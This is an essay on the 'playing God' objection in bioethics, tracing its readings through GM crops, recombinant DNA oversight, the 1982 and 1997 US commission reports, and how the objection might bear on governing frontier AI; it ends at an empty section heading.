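# The "playing God" objection in bioethics and what it implies for governing advanced AI

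## The "playing God" objection and its three readings

In June 1998 the future King Charles III attacked genetically modified (GM) crops in the *Daily Telegraph*. Modified soya was already entering Britain from the Americas, and multinational companies were seeking approval to grow GM crops as well, Farmers Weekly's *Prince launches attack on GM crops* (1998) reported that day. In *The Seeds of Disaster*, the Prince of Wales (1998) wrote that putting genes from one species into another with which it could never breed "takes mankind into realms that belong to God, and to God alone". He also thought that farming should respect "natural limits to our ambitions" and that nobody knew how releasing these plants would affect human health or the environment in the long run.

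The playing-God objection is the charge that people who use a technology take on powers or make decisions that humans should not. Critics have brought it against genetic engineering, cloning, nanotechnology and geoengineering (large-scale schemes to alter the climate). *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) cites the ethicist Clive Hamilton's definition, that humans play God when they cross into a domain of control beyond their "rightful place". This definition does not specify what makes a place rightful. Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda (2024), in *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, reviewed 58 articles and found that writers sometimes use the metaphor as if it were an argument. A metaphor has no premises to check, so anyone who wants to answer the charge or act on it must first work out which argument the speaker has in mind.

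In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) distinguish three readings of the "playing God" objection as part of their argument that it gives no special reason against creating artificial life. They were writing after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome in 2010. The distinction is useful well beyond that case because each reading needs different evidence and supports a different policy.

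### The sacredness reading

On the sacredness reading, some domain, such as life, the genome or the making of persons, is off limits whatever the results. Douglas and colleagues describe its openly religious form, in which humans usurp the role of a higher being. Laura Hartman, who has written on the charge as it applies to climate engineering, breaks it into three steps: certain tasks belong to God, humans who take them on do wrong, and bad consequences will probably follow. A critic who believes that the genome belongs to God can object without the third step. That makes this an intrinsic objection, one that holds an act wrong in itself, apart from its risks and benefits. The objection need not be religious, since many people with no religion feel that some acts violate the natural order.

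No safety trial can rebut the claim that a realm belongs to God alone. A defender of the technology has to show that the boundary does not exist, that it lies elsewhere, or that the critic does not really believe in it. Some theologians have made such arguments. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* (2020) describes branches of theology in which responsible gene editing counts as joining God in creation. It also presents the argument that a God whose prerogatives need guarding against technology is a lesser God, who must shrink as human abilities grow. The Prince's article shows how a critic can weaken the claim without noticing. He exempted "certain highly beneficial and specific medical applications" from his objection. Unless he could explain why healing falls on the human side of the boundary, he was weighing benefits, which undermines the claim that the realm belongs to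 God alone.

If this reading is sound, it supports a permanent ban with no review date, because no evidence about outcomes could count against the ban. The political difficulty is that people who do not share the belief would also have to obey the law. Bovenkerk (2020), in *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, observes that societies tend to treat such arguments as private matters for that reason. She objects that excluding them biases public decisions towards those most eager to use the new technology.

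### The hubris reading

On the hubris reading, an act is at fault because it expresses arrogance or a drive to master what people ought to accept. Douglas and colleagues give the example of parents who select or modify embryos to get a "designer" child, when the fitting attitude to a child is acceptance and gratitude. Bovenkerk thinks that critics who talk of playing God usually mean something like this, in a secular sense. She interprets the objection as a protest against pretensions to control, which is as old as the Greek idea of hubris and familiar from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. She takes it as a call for modesty rather than a decisive argument against genetic modification.

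Evidence about the people involved can answer this charge, but good results cannot, because an arrogant act can turn out well. A biologist who builds a microbe to make a medicine may have no grandiose attitude, in which case the objection fails for her. Another reply attributes the fault to circumstance rather than character. The 2021 article *Synthetic Biology* grants that humans show a destructive tendency to expand and consume, but attributes it to the way societies have organised their economies, not to human biology. On this view, whether artificial organisms add to the damage depends on control and regulation.

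The hubris reading rarely supports a ban on the act itself, since one person can do humbly what another does arrogantly. It supports demands on the people who act: who may hold a licence, whom they must answer to, and whether anyone inside the project has the authority to stop it. Because laws regulate motives poorly, demands about character tend in practice to become demands about institutions.

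### The unforeseeable-consequences reading

The remaining complaint is that humans know too little about the results of an act to risk it. According to Douglas and colleagues, critics who make this complaint in biology usually picture living systems in a delicate balance that intervention is likely to upset. The Prince stressed that nobody can recall genetic material once it is loose in the environment, and that a mistake would be a kind of self-perpetuating pollution. He pointed to BSE, the cattle disease, as a disaster that nobody had foreseen. He also disliked where the burden of proof lay, because regulators seemed to presume that they had no reason to stop a crop until someone showed it to be unsafe. The precautionary principle reverses that presumption by requiring those who propose a possibly harmful activity to show that it is safe.

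Ordinary evidence matters to this reading in a way it does not to the other two. Field trials, monitoring and a long record without accidents all count against the objection, as does evidence that the accepted alternative is just as poorly understood. This reading therefore supports precautions that regulators lift or relax as knowledge grows. One is a moratorium, which is temporary or ends when stated conditions are met. By the Prince's account, English Nature (the official conservation body) and others had already called for one on at least one GM crop. Another is graded containment, in which safety measures become stricter as the estimated risk of the work rises and regulators can relax them when the estimate falls.

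Some knowledge, though, comes only from trying the intervention. Animal studies can reduce the uncertainty about what an edited gene will do two generations later, but nobody can observe the effects in human grandchildren until those grandchildren exist. If people cannot get the missing knowledge at a tolerable risk, a moratorium that waits for it is effectively a permanent ban. Much of the argument over precaution is about whether research can reduce the uncertainty.

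### The same embryo under each reading

Suppose an embryo carries the mutations for sickle cell anaemia, a painful inherited blood disease. A clinician corrects the gene, and the child is born healthy and passes the correction on. This is germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change.

*The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* reports that some religious critics think the clinician has done wrong even though the child is free of the disease. Better tools would not change their judgment.

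A critic of hubris would want to know who is doing the editing and why. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) reports that Cathy Tie's start-up planned to edit embryos only to prevent disease. It also quotes Chase Denecke of a rival firm, Bootstrap Bio, who thought that preventing illness was not enough: "We want to make peoples' lives actually better." The critic might let Tie proceed and condemn Denecke, even though both would alter the same kind of cell. The critic might also question Tie's decision to name her company Manhattan Project.

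Tim Hunt, who heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, worried about error, telling NPR that a mistake in an embryo "passes onto all future generations". Hunt's organisation and two scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium. The biologist Paul Knoepfler asked for a temporary moratorium after researchers at Columbia University reported more precise edits in laboratory embryos. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, welcomed the research itself as exciting.

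*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie's company, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, Hunt's reason for a halt disappears. The religious critic's reason remains, and the critic of hubris will ask what the company plans to sell next. Malcolm Collins, who supports several such ventures, answers the charge of playing God by saying that people would have said the same about any past technology. This reminder of past false alarms has some force against the unforeseeable-consequences reading, but little against the sacredness and hubris readings, which don't depend on forecasts.

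### Bioethics commissions

Governments have often referred disputes like this one to a bioethics commission, an official body that advises on the ethics of biology and medicine but cannot make law. A president, minister or legislature appoints the members, typically scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and sometimes theologians, who hear testimony, debate, and publish a report with recommendations. A legislature may then pass a statute, an agency may write the advice into its rules or grant conditions, researchers may adopt it voluntarily, or everyone may ignore it. In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that no researcher keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. In the United States, the controversy over the Venter Institute's bacterium prompted a presidential commission to meet and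 report. Occasionally a committee is more directly involved in the decision. Bovenkerk mentions a Dutch committee that, when deciding on licences, considered whether a proposed genetic modification would violate an animal's "integrity", roughly its wholeness as a member of its species. Philosophers have struggled to justify that notion, but for a time it helped determine what Dutch laboratories could do.

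### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes from month to month. In late 2026 these are very large neural networks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train them first on enormous amounts of text and code, and then by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. One model can write software, work through a mathematical proof and advise on an illness. It can also run as an agent, carrying out a long job without a person directing each step.

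METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. It found that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical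 arguments.

AI is now speeding up AI development. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot see most of the grounds for the estimate. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans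 at nearly all cognitive tasks) within a year.

### From living things to machines

Commentators have already raised the "playing God" objection against AI companies. USA Today's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) says the companies may not be trying to play God but seem to be "driving toward a vision of god-like AI". Much of this commentary concerns users who treat a chatbot as a deity, a worry with no real counterpart in biology.

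The playing-God objection took shape in disputes about organisms, and not all of it transfers directly to AI. The sacredness reading depends on a protected domain, and the domains that critics of biology named do not include computer programs. To use it against AI, a critic must show that building a mind is a way of making persons, or name something else that AI violates. The hubris reading concerns the people who act, so it applies whether they work with cells or computer chips. The third reading, ignorance of consequences, can apply to any technology, but critics of biology based it on the fact that organisms reproduce, spread and pass on their errors, so a critic of AI has to supply other grounds. For the governance of frontier AI, the question is which readings depend on facts about living things, and whether the restraints that each reading justified in biology still make sense without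 those facts.

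## Genetic engineering and the first commission report, 1970 to 1982

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, gave the playing-God objection its best-known wording a few years before anyone spliced a gene. In *Fabricated Man* (1970), his book on the ethics of genetic control, he wrote that "men ought not to play God before they learn to be men", and that once they have learned it they will not play God. Ramsey thought that anyone wise enough to go ahead would no longer want to, so his objection is permanent, unlike a moratorium that lasts until people are wise enough. It concerns character, which makes it a version of the hubris reading, and he meant it religiously. Others who use the phrase often do not, though a contributor to the Eubios Ethics Institute's *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* observes that it still draws much of its force from religion.

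Baumiller's *Book Review of Fabricated Man* (1971) describes three essays by Ramsey, the first of which opposes the eugenic proposals of the geneticist Hermann Muller. Muller wanted to improve humanity by offering women the sperm of men with superior traits, but his idea of a superior man kept changing. Lenin was on his first list of donors and disappeared from it during the Cold War, according to *Splicing Life* (1982), a US presidential bioethics commission's report on genetic engineering. The report also cites Ramsey's practical point that, while techniques for altering embryos were still imperfect, doctors would have to examine the embryos they had treated and discard or abort the abnormal ones.

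At this stage theologians and scientists argued directly with each other. In September 1970 Ramsey (1970) wrote to the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whose views he had discussed in his book, saying he regretted any misinterpretation and hoped Lederberg would review the book at length.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one species and attach it to the DNA of another. They called the product recombinant DNA, and laypeople called the technique gene splicing. By the President's Commission's account, scientists in the field were the first to raise the alarm. One planned experiment would have put SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters, into a bacterium closely related to one that lives in the human body. Researchers wondered what would happen if the bacterium escaped and made billions of copies of its new gene.

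In 1973 molecular biologists published a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In the summer of 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a second letter, urging colleagues to observe a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with four lawyers and a large group of journalists, and proposed resuming most of the work under containment. Containment can be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a bacterial strain too weak to survive outside one. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Some AI companies now follow this pattern, known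 as graded containment, in defining their own safety levels.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the principle into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, known as RAC, issued guidelines in June 1976. They were binding on all federally funded researchers, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Members of one Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, but none passed. Some towns acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory, extended the guidelines to industry. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster". He also suspected that they were not thinking about mankind and were in it for the thrill. Containment could reduce the risk of disease, but it could not address his concern about the scientists' motives.

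RAC relaxed the guidelines step by step as scientists gained experience. By 1982 investigators had found no injury from a spliced organism, and for most experiments the burden of proof had shifted from researchers showing safety to opponents showing danger. Early that year RAC still declined to make the guidelines voluntary, partly because some members feared that states and towns would impose stricter rules of their own. This history fits the unforeseeable-consequences reading well, since the restrictions loosened as knowledge improved.

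The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed but notes that its broader implications remain controversial. One common charge is that the scientists reduced a moral question to laboratory safety. This is accurate as a description of the meeting, which Berg and colleagues said was held to review progress and discuss how to deal with "potential biohazards". The President's Commission made much the same complaint about the debate that followed. It said people had worried about mistakes in the laboratory, when success in manipulating genes could also have enormous consequences for society.

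The scientists had a reason for keeping the question narrow, though. A committee can estimate the chance that a bacterium will escape and choose a laboratory to match the risk, but it can't assign a containment level to a worry about how genetic engineering will affect people's idea of themselves. The drawback was that when the estimates of danger later fell, the rules were relaxed, and no public body had the other questions on its agenda.

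### The letter of June 1980

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium that could break down oil. Within days the heads of the National Council of Churches (a Protestant body), the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference wrote President Carter an open letter about their concerns over genetic engineering. They warned that history shows there will always be people who think it appropriate to "correct" others by genetic means, to fit their own vision of humanity. With the tools finally at hand, they wrote, "those who would play God will be tempted as never before."

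In that sentence the secretaries used the phrase to accuse people who want power over others of hubris. Elsewhere they argued from the limits of human knowledge, as the Prince of Wales would in 1998. Regulators had been able to ban the pesticide DDT, but it might be impossible to recall a living thing that reproduces. They also asked whether companies should decide the use of new life forms by profit alone. They did not say that the genome was off limits, and they granted that new organisms might cure disease. They asked for a process in which people from across society would consider the matter and advise the government, followed by revised patent laws and international guidelines.

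The President's Commission, which answered them, had been studying ethical problems in medicine and research since July 1979, according to its *Summing Up* (1983). It added genetic engineering to its topics at the urging of Carter's science adviser. It surveyed the government and found at least 15 agencies actually or potentially involved in the field, none of them in charge of the ethical questions about human uses. The commission left out laboratory hazards because others were dealing with them.

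The commission then asked the three religious bodies to name scholars who could explain the basis for the warning in their own traditions. One of the three scholars, Seymour Siegel of the Jewish Theological Seminary, was also a commissioner. Other theologians, including Ramsey, served as commentators.

### The phrase under analysis

The President's Commission reported that the scholars saw genetic engineering as a matter of responsibility and did not think it usurped powers that humans should not have. In their account, the gods of pagan religion inhabit nature, which makes nature untouchable, while the God of the Bible stands above it. Humans are in some sense "co-creators" who are responsible for what they make.

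The commission next considered what people might mean by the phrase. The first possibility was awe that humans were close to understanding how life works, a power that seemed godlike. Someone who uses the phrase this way is expressing wonder and concern without yet making an objection. Copernicus and Darwin had also unsettled people's sense of their place in the world, but molecular biologists went further because they could act on their discoveries.

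A critic might mean instead that gene splicing interferes with nature. If interfering means causing changes that would not otherwise have happened, everyone interferes with nature, including a doctor who prescribes eyeglasses. If it means breaking the laws of nature, nobody can do it, and gene splicing works by those laws. The commission added that, in some religious views, only God can suspend natural laws, so even believing that humans could play God in this way would be hubris.

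Neither descriptive sense therefore supports an objection to gene splicing in particular, since one would condemn everything and the other nothing. A critic can still say that gene splicing violates God's purposes, or an order in nature that people ought to respect. The commission replied that such a claim needs a reason, and that none of the three appointed scholars had given a reason to object to the technology as such. They had spoken of a duty to use God-given powers for human benefit.

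This is fair evidence about the traditions that had made the complaint, but it does not rule out the sacredness reading. In October 1982 Pope John Paul II praised gene splicing that aimed to help people with chromosomal diseases and, in the same address, condemned experimental manipulation of the human embryo. He set a limit that no benefit could override, but he applied it to the embryo rather than the gene. The commission quoted him in a footnote and did not examine that limit.

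### Crossing species lines

The public's strongest objection was to "creating new life forms". In a National Science Foundation survey, almost two thirds of Americans said that scientists should not pursue such studies, although they generally opposed restrictions on research. The President's Commission took the phrase to mean combining DNA from species that cannot breed with each other. It pointed out that talk of "breaching" a barrier assumes that a barrier exists. Anyone who thinks it intrinsically wrong to cross species lines must also condemn the mule and the tangelo (a cross between a tangerine and a grapefruit). DNA also passes between species without human help, although the biologist Robert Sinsheimer had warned that this did not make a vast increase in such transfers harmless.

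One of the two remaining worries was that spliced organisms, unlike mules, can reproduce, so a mistake could multiply beyond control. The commission regarded this as a worry about consequences and left it to RAC.

The other concerned mixtures of human and animal. The commission asked whether genetic engineers might produce a group of partly human "virtual slaves" to do people's bidding. The heightened intelligence and sensibility that would make such creatures useful would also make it harder to justify keeping them in service. The commission wrote that nobody should dismiss the idea as fanciful, considering how much gratuitous suffering people have inflicted on other animals. It named two questions for further study: which characteristics set humans apart, and whether the wrong lies in giving a creature only some of them or in depriving a being that might have been fully human of the chance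 to become one. The commission expected no such hybrids in the foreseeable future and did not try to answer these questions.

The commission concluded from these worries that someone who warns against playing God thinks people lack the knowledge or wisdom to use the abilities they have. Lacking knowledge means being unable to foresee the consequences, and lacking wisdom means being unable to cope with them. If that is the "rational kernel" of the warning, then gene splicing is not wrong in itself and can be wrong only because of its possible consequences. The stories of Frankenstein, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the golem (a creature of clay in Jewish legend) carry the same warning, since the people in them try to extend their control and end up with less of it. The commission compared the warning to the Socratic injunction "know thyself".

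Here the intrinsic objection turned into the unforeseeable-consequences reading, a step that depends on a narrow idea of wisdom. A wise person can cope with results, but also knows which results are worth wanting. Suppose that the makers of the part-human servants foresee everything and that the servants never rebel. There may still be a serious wrong, because the servants may have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. The commission had described this case well only two paragraphs earlier, but the kernel it drew from the objection leaves the case out.

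The commission then considered a version of the species argument that concerns only consequences. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had asked whether anyone had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". The commission answered that evolution has no plan, and that a trait which helps at one time can be lethal at another. If the climate changed, the ability to alter crops quickly might avert a famine. But the commission took seriously the worry that doctors who removed an apparently harmful gene from a population might also remove an unknown benefit. The sickle-cell gene, for example, causes disease in people with two copies but protects people with one copy against malaria. Population geneticists thought even tiny losses of this kind were serious because they add up over many generations, while medical geneticists expected medicine to make up for them.

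### Three kinds of uncertainty

If the warning is about consequences, what people do not know about those consequences matters. The President's Commission distinguished three things they might not know.

Occurrence uncertainty is doubt about whether an event will happen. For example, an inserted gene might malfunction, or a treatment aimed at a patient's blood cells might also alter the eggs or sperm. Drug regulators routinely deal with this kind of doubt. Everyone agrees that a safe and effective drug is good, and trials test whether a particular drug is safe and effective.

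Ethical uncertainty is doubt about whether an outcome would be good even if it were sure to happen. The commission's example was research into improving people's memory by genetic means. Even if a trial showed that the method worked, people would still disagree about whether anyone should use it.

Conceptual uncertainty arises when a technology unsettles the ideas people use to judge it. Most people think that parents should prevent serious defects in their children if they can do so safely, but that a duty to enhance good traits is weaker. If genetic engineering could greatly improve children's cognitive skills, a level now considered normal might come to count as a defect, and parents' duties would grow.

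The distinction shows the limits of expertise. The commission noted that a geneticist may be able to put the chance of some harm at 5 percent, but has no special authority on whether that risk is acceptable or whether the burden falls unfairly on some people. A moratorium can help with occurrence uncertainty by allowing time to gather evidence, but more animal experiments won't show whether better memory is worth having.

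### The cost of refusing, and the oversight proposed

The President's Commission denied that refusing the technology was the morally safe choice. Gene splicing might cure hereditary diseases, so to turn away from it "would itself raise serious ethical problems". A country that stopped important research would instead risk depriving people of great benefits, and defenders of the sacredness reading have to acknowledge that risk.

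The commission also argued that a ban would fail because researchers and investors would go elsewhere. It suggested that expecting humanity to give up such a technology overlooks the limits of human self-restraint, a weakness the critics themselves had stressed. Researchers had, however, stopped some experiments in 1974 just because colleagues asked them to. But that pause was short and covered only part of the field, and no industry yet depended on the technique. By 1982 about 200 new companies had formed to pursue genetic engineering.

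The commission approved the work and asked for better oversight. It found no reason to call any current or planned form of genetic engineering intrinsically wrong. It wanted especially close scrutiny of changes that descendants would inherit, and it called enhancement problematic because the line between treating a disease and improving a healthy person is hard to draw. It thought society needed a way to give something like a patient's informed consent to the work.

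RAC could not provide this as it stood. It had concentrated on laboratory accidents, and it belonged to NIH, which paid for most of the research. The commission compared this with the conflicts of interest that had plagued the Atomic Energy Commission. It offered several alternatives:

- a body outside the government with public and private members;
- a revived committee of federal agencies;
- a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, possibly with a majority of non-scientists;
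- or the addition of the subject to the work of its own successor.

Whatever its form, the new body should at least be able to make federal agencies publish its regulatory recommendations and then adopt or reject them with reasons.

### Verhey on the missing theology

The Christian ethicist Allen Verhey thought the commission had emptied the phrase of its religious content. According to a 2011 article by the religion scholar Paul Lauritzen in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, Verhey summed up the commission's version as "Wow! Human powers are awesome. Let's not play around!" For Verhey, the phrase invokes a perspective in which God made humans free and creative but also finite. Lauritzen suggested that someone with this perspective might welcome correcting genetic defects but resist enhancement as dangerous pride.

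*Splicing Life* partly supports him. The commission decided that religious and secular observers had essentially the same concerns, and that it need not keep to the religious form. It kept a warning about "fallibility and ignorance". Christians also speak of sin, in which people knowingly do wrong. The National Council of Churches (1986) listed "disease, sin and mortality" among the theological premises of its own policy on genetics. The commission did discuss dictators, eugenics and the Nazis, but as unacceptable uses, several pages after it had finished with playing God. The secretaries' letter had applied that phrase to the people who wanted to correct humanity.

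The commission's theology came from its scholars, who told it that humans may alter nature. Verhey (2002), in *Christians and the Genome Project*, agreed. He saw no reason why human dominion should stop short of the genome, since nothing that God made is God. But he differed over what the power is for. He thought that modern people reach for the latest technique to relieve suffering without asking what would be wise, and that parents who design a perfect child turn a gift into a product.

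Verhey and the commission reached similar practical conclusions, since both were wary of enhancement. But the commission was wary mainly because nobody could draw a clear line between enhancement and treatment. If somebody drew one, the commission would have much less reason for caution, while Verhey's reason would remain. Still, the commission had tried to find out what "playing God" meant, whereas its successor in 2010 rejected the phrase as unhelpful.

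### Evans on means and ends

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans made a broader accusation, subtitling his chapter on the President's Commission "The 'Neutral' Triumph of Formal Rationality". Formal rationality is reasoning about the best means to ends that everyone takes for granted, such as health or safety. Evans contrasted it with argument about whether the ends are right. According to a Louisville Institute summary of his research in progress, also titled *Playing God?*, he analysed writing on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995 and found that theological arguments had lost ground, as had secular arguments that appealed to duty instead of results. His preliminary explanation was that bioethics had come to depend on the state rather than voluntary bodies for money and legitimacy.

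In a favourable review, *Squelching moral debate*, Lammers (2002) describes the mechanism. Scientists announced what they thought should happen, and theologians accused them of hubris. The scientists feared regulators, so they proposed advisory commissions with no power to regulate. The bioethicists who joined these commissions declined to debate the purposes of the research, and legislators, who felt they lacked the expertise, left the subject to them. On this account, the bioethicists "give cover" to the scientists, and both the theologians and the public lose their say.

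This origin story fits RAC better than it fits the President's Commission. Clergy, not geneticists, asked for the commission's study of genetic engineering. The commission told the government to take oversight away from the agency that funded the scientists and to keep geneticists from dominating the new body. It also considered ends, writing that the issue was "toward what objectives" people should guide the new powers. It spent pages on whether genetic enhancement would undermine equality of opportunity, change family ties or tempt governments to treat social problems as genetic defects.

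But the commission answered almost none of these questions. It said it would not try to resolve them because conclusions would be premature, and it expected legal controls to focus on tangible harms. The effect was immediate. *Gene splicing*, a Christian Science Monitor opinion piece from January 1983, complained that witnesses at the congressional hearings on the report had discussed how to proceed but not whether to. Evans's thesis is therefore more convincing about the results of the commission's work than about its discussions. Congress never set up a Genetic Engineering Commission to continue the discussion. Instead, RAC took on human gene therapy and reviewed proposals one trial at a time.

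## Human cloning and the argument from hubris, 1997 to 2009

On 23 February 1997 the British newspaper *The Observer* was the first to report that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues had fused a cell from a ewe's udder with an egg whose nucleus they had removed. A surrogate ewe gave birth to Dolly, a near-exact genetic twin of an animal six years older. Biologists call the method somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm.

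Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 fused eggs. Only 29 of the eggs grew into embryos fit to transfer to the 13 surrogate ewes, so most of the losses happened before any ewe was pregnant. But a single healthy lamb could not show how often cloning would lead to late miscarriage or deformity, the outcomes that mattered for a human child.

On 24 February, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to advise him within 90 days on cloning and "possible federal actions to prevent its abuse". A week later he barred federal money for cloning people. The commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) came out on 9 June and dealt only with nuclear transfer meant to produce a child. It left aside research on embryos that nobody intended to implant, a decision that mattered a great deal later.

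### Five ways of not being God

The commission asked Courtney Campbell, an ethicist at Oregon State University, to survey what religious thinkers had said about cloning. Campbell (1997), in *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning*, found five claims behind the warning against playing God:

- Humans should not probe the deepest secrets of life.
- They lack God's knowledge of how things will turn out.
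- They lack God's power to control how things turn out.
- They have no authority over the beginning and end of life.
- They judge by self-interest, where God acts from self-giving love.

The *Religious Perspectives* chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's report has almost the same list. Its analysis is better than that in *Splicing Life*, which had reduced the charge to a warning about consequences. The claims about knowledge and power belong to the unforeseeable-consequences reading, and more animal experiments could weaken them, but no experiment can weaken the claims about secrets and authority, which belong to the sacredness reading. The claim about motive is the hubris reading.

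After separating the five, Campbell and the commission both summed them up as a reminder that humans are finite and fallible. That summary leaves out the claim about authority. Even a surgeon who never makes a mistake needs the patient's permission to operate, and a critic who thinks only God may decide how a human life begins would still object to a cloning clinic with a perfect record.

Campbell thought that arguments using the phrase "playing God" were "seldom sound or sufficient", because speakers tend to offer it as a conclusion without stating the premises. He also reported that theologians disagreed about it. The Protestant Ted Peters accepted Paul Ramsey's rule that people should not play God, but thought it left open what being human requires. Peters wanted people to "play human", which includes using their creativity, and he found no theological principle that cloning necessarily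 violates.

### What the religious traditions thought

Campbell gave each of ten traditions a traffic-light rating that corresponded to a policy. Red meant a permanent ban, flashing red meant a moratorium, amber meant regulation, and green meant reliance on professional guidelines.

| Tradition | Cloning research | Cloning a child |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Catholic | Permanent ban | Permanent ban |
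| Orthodox Christian | Permanent ban | Permanent ban |
| Conservative evangelical | Permanent ban | Permanent ban |
| African American churches | Moratorium | Permanent ban |
| Hindu | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Native American | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Islamic | Regulation | Moratorium |
| Buddhist | Moratorium | Regulation |
| Jewish | Regulation | Regulation |
| Mainline Protestant | Guidelines or regulation | Regulation |

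The ratings are Campbell's judgments. Few of these traditions had an official position, and he had only weeks to read the literature and interview people. Still, the ratings show that religious critics objected for different reasons. The Vatican had raised an intrinsic objection in 1987, ten years before Dolly, condemning cloning because it separates procreation from the sexual union of a married couple. Black churches remembered the abuse of African Americans in medical research and asked who would bear the risks and who would benefit. Some Buddhist scholars saw cloning as one more way of being born, and worried more about the embryos and animals that research would destroy. On Campbell's account, Hindus cannot make the "playing God" charge in its usual form, because in an ultimate sense the self already is God.

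Jewish scholars went furthest in allowing exceptions. Rabbi Moshe Tendler imagined a sterile man, the last of his line after his whole family had died in the Holocaust, and told the commission, "I would certainly clone him." Rabbi Barry Freundel argued that if people weigh the costs and benefits as well as they can and go ahead, God is responsible for what they could not have foreseen. Sakim, an elder of the Muskogee people, was less willing to excuse human ignorance. He said people were becoming more like the Creator every day, but "it is only our abilities that are growing that way", not their judgment.

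### Why the proposed ban rested on safety

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that it was morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone, with public or private money, to try to create a child by nuclear transfer. It asked private clinics to refrain voluntarily and asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. It also wanted an oversight body to report on the science and the ethics before the ban expired.

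The members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission chose safety partly because they could agree on it, but not on the many other objections they had heard. The commission's chapter on law, *Legal and Policy Considerations*, gives two further reasons. A country that separates church and state cannot rest a law on theology alone. American courts also treat decisions about having children as a fundamental liberty. If the courts decided that cloning was a form of procreation, the government would need a compelling reason to forbid it. Physical danger to the child would probably be enough, but guesses about a clone's psychology might not be.

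John Robertson, a law professor, objected to the safety argument on the grounds that a cloned child would not exist without the procedure. Unless the child's life was so bad that it was not worth living, cloning had not made it worse off, so an attempt counted as an experiment for the child's benefit. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Considerations* replies that this argument would excuse any amount of suffering so long as the alternative was never being conceived. It adds that Derek Parfit, the philosopher who posed the problem, also rejected the conclusion. Parfit held that parents who could instead have a different child without the burden have as strong a reason to do so as they would have to spare the same child that burden.

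Parfit's answer works for couples who have another way to have a child. It is weaker for people who can have a genetically related child only through cloning. In their case, the commission relied on the ordinary rule of medical research that nobody may try a drug on people after a single animal success. The rule is sound, but it blocks cloning only until the evidence improves.

The expiry date follows from that, because a ban that rests on danger should end if the danger does, and the members doubted that Congress would repeal it. Repeal usually takes a determined lobby, and they expected few people ever to want cloning, so a permanent law might remain because nobody fought it. RAC, the federal committee on gene splicing, had set a precedent by saying it would not "at present" consider proposals to alter the human germline. The members also worried about careless drafting, since several state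 bills introduced within weeks of Dolly would have outlawed copying cells and DNA in ordinary laboratories.

In *Resistance and Meaning*, Campbell (1998) argued that the commission had settled the matter by its choice of framework. It asked whether the benefits of cloning outweighed the risks and whether the difference justified limiting freedom. Under that framework, harms to the meaning of parenthood counted as speculation, because critics could not prove them before cloning happened. Campbell wanted the advocates to carry the burden of proof. His complaint closely resembles John Evans's charge that the 1982 commission debated means and took the ends for granted. It is right about the recommendations but less fair to the rest of the report, which sets out the other objections at length and describes the question of a permanent ban as open.

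### Objections that safety would not answer

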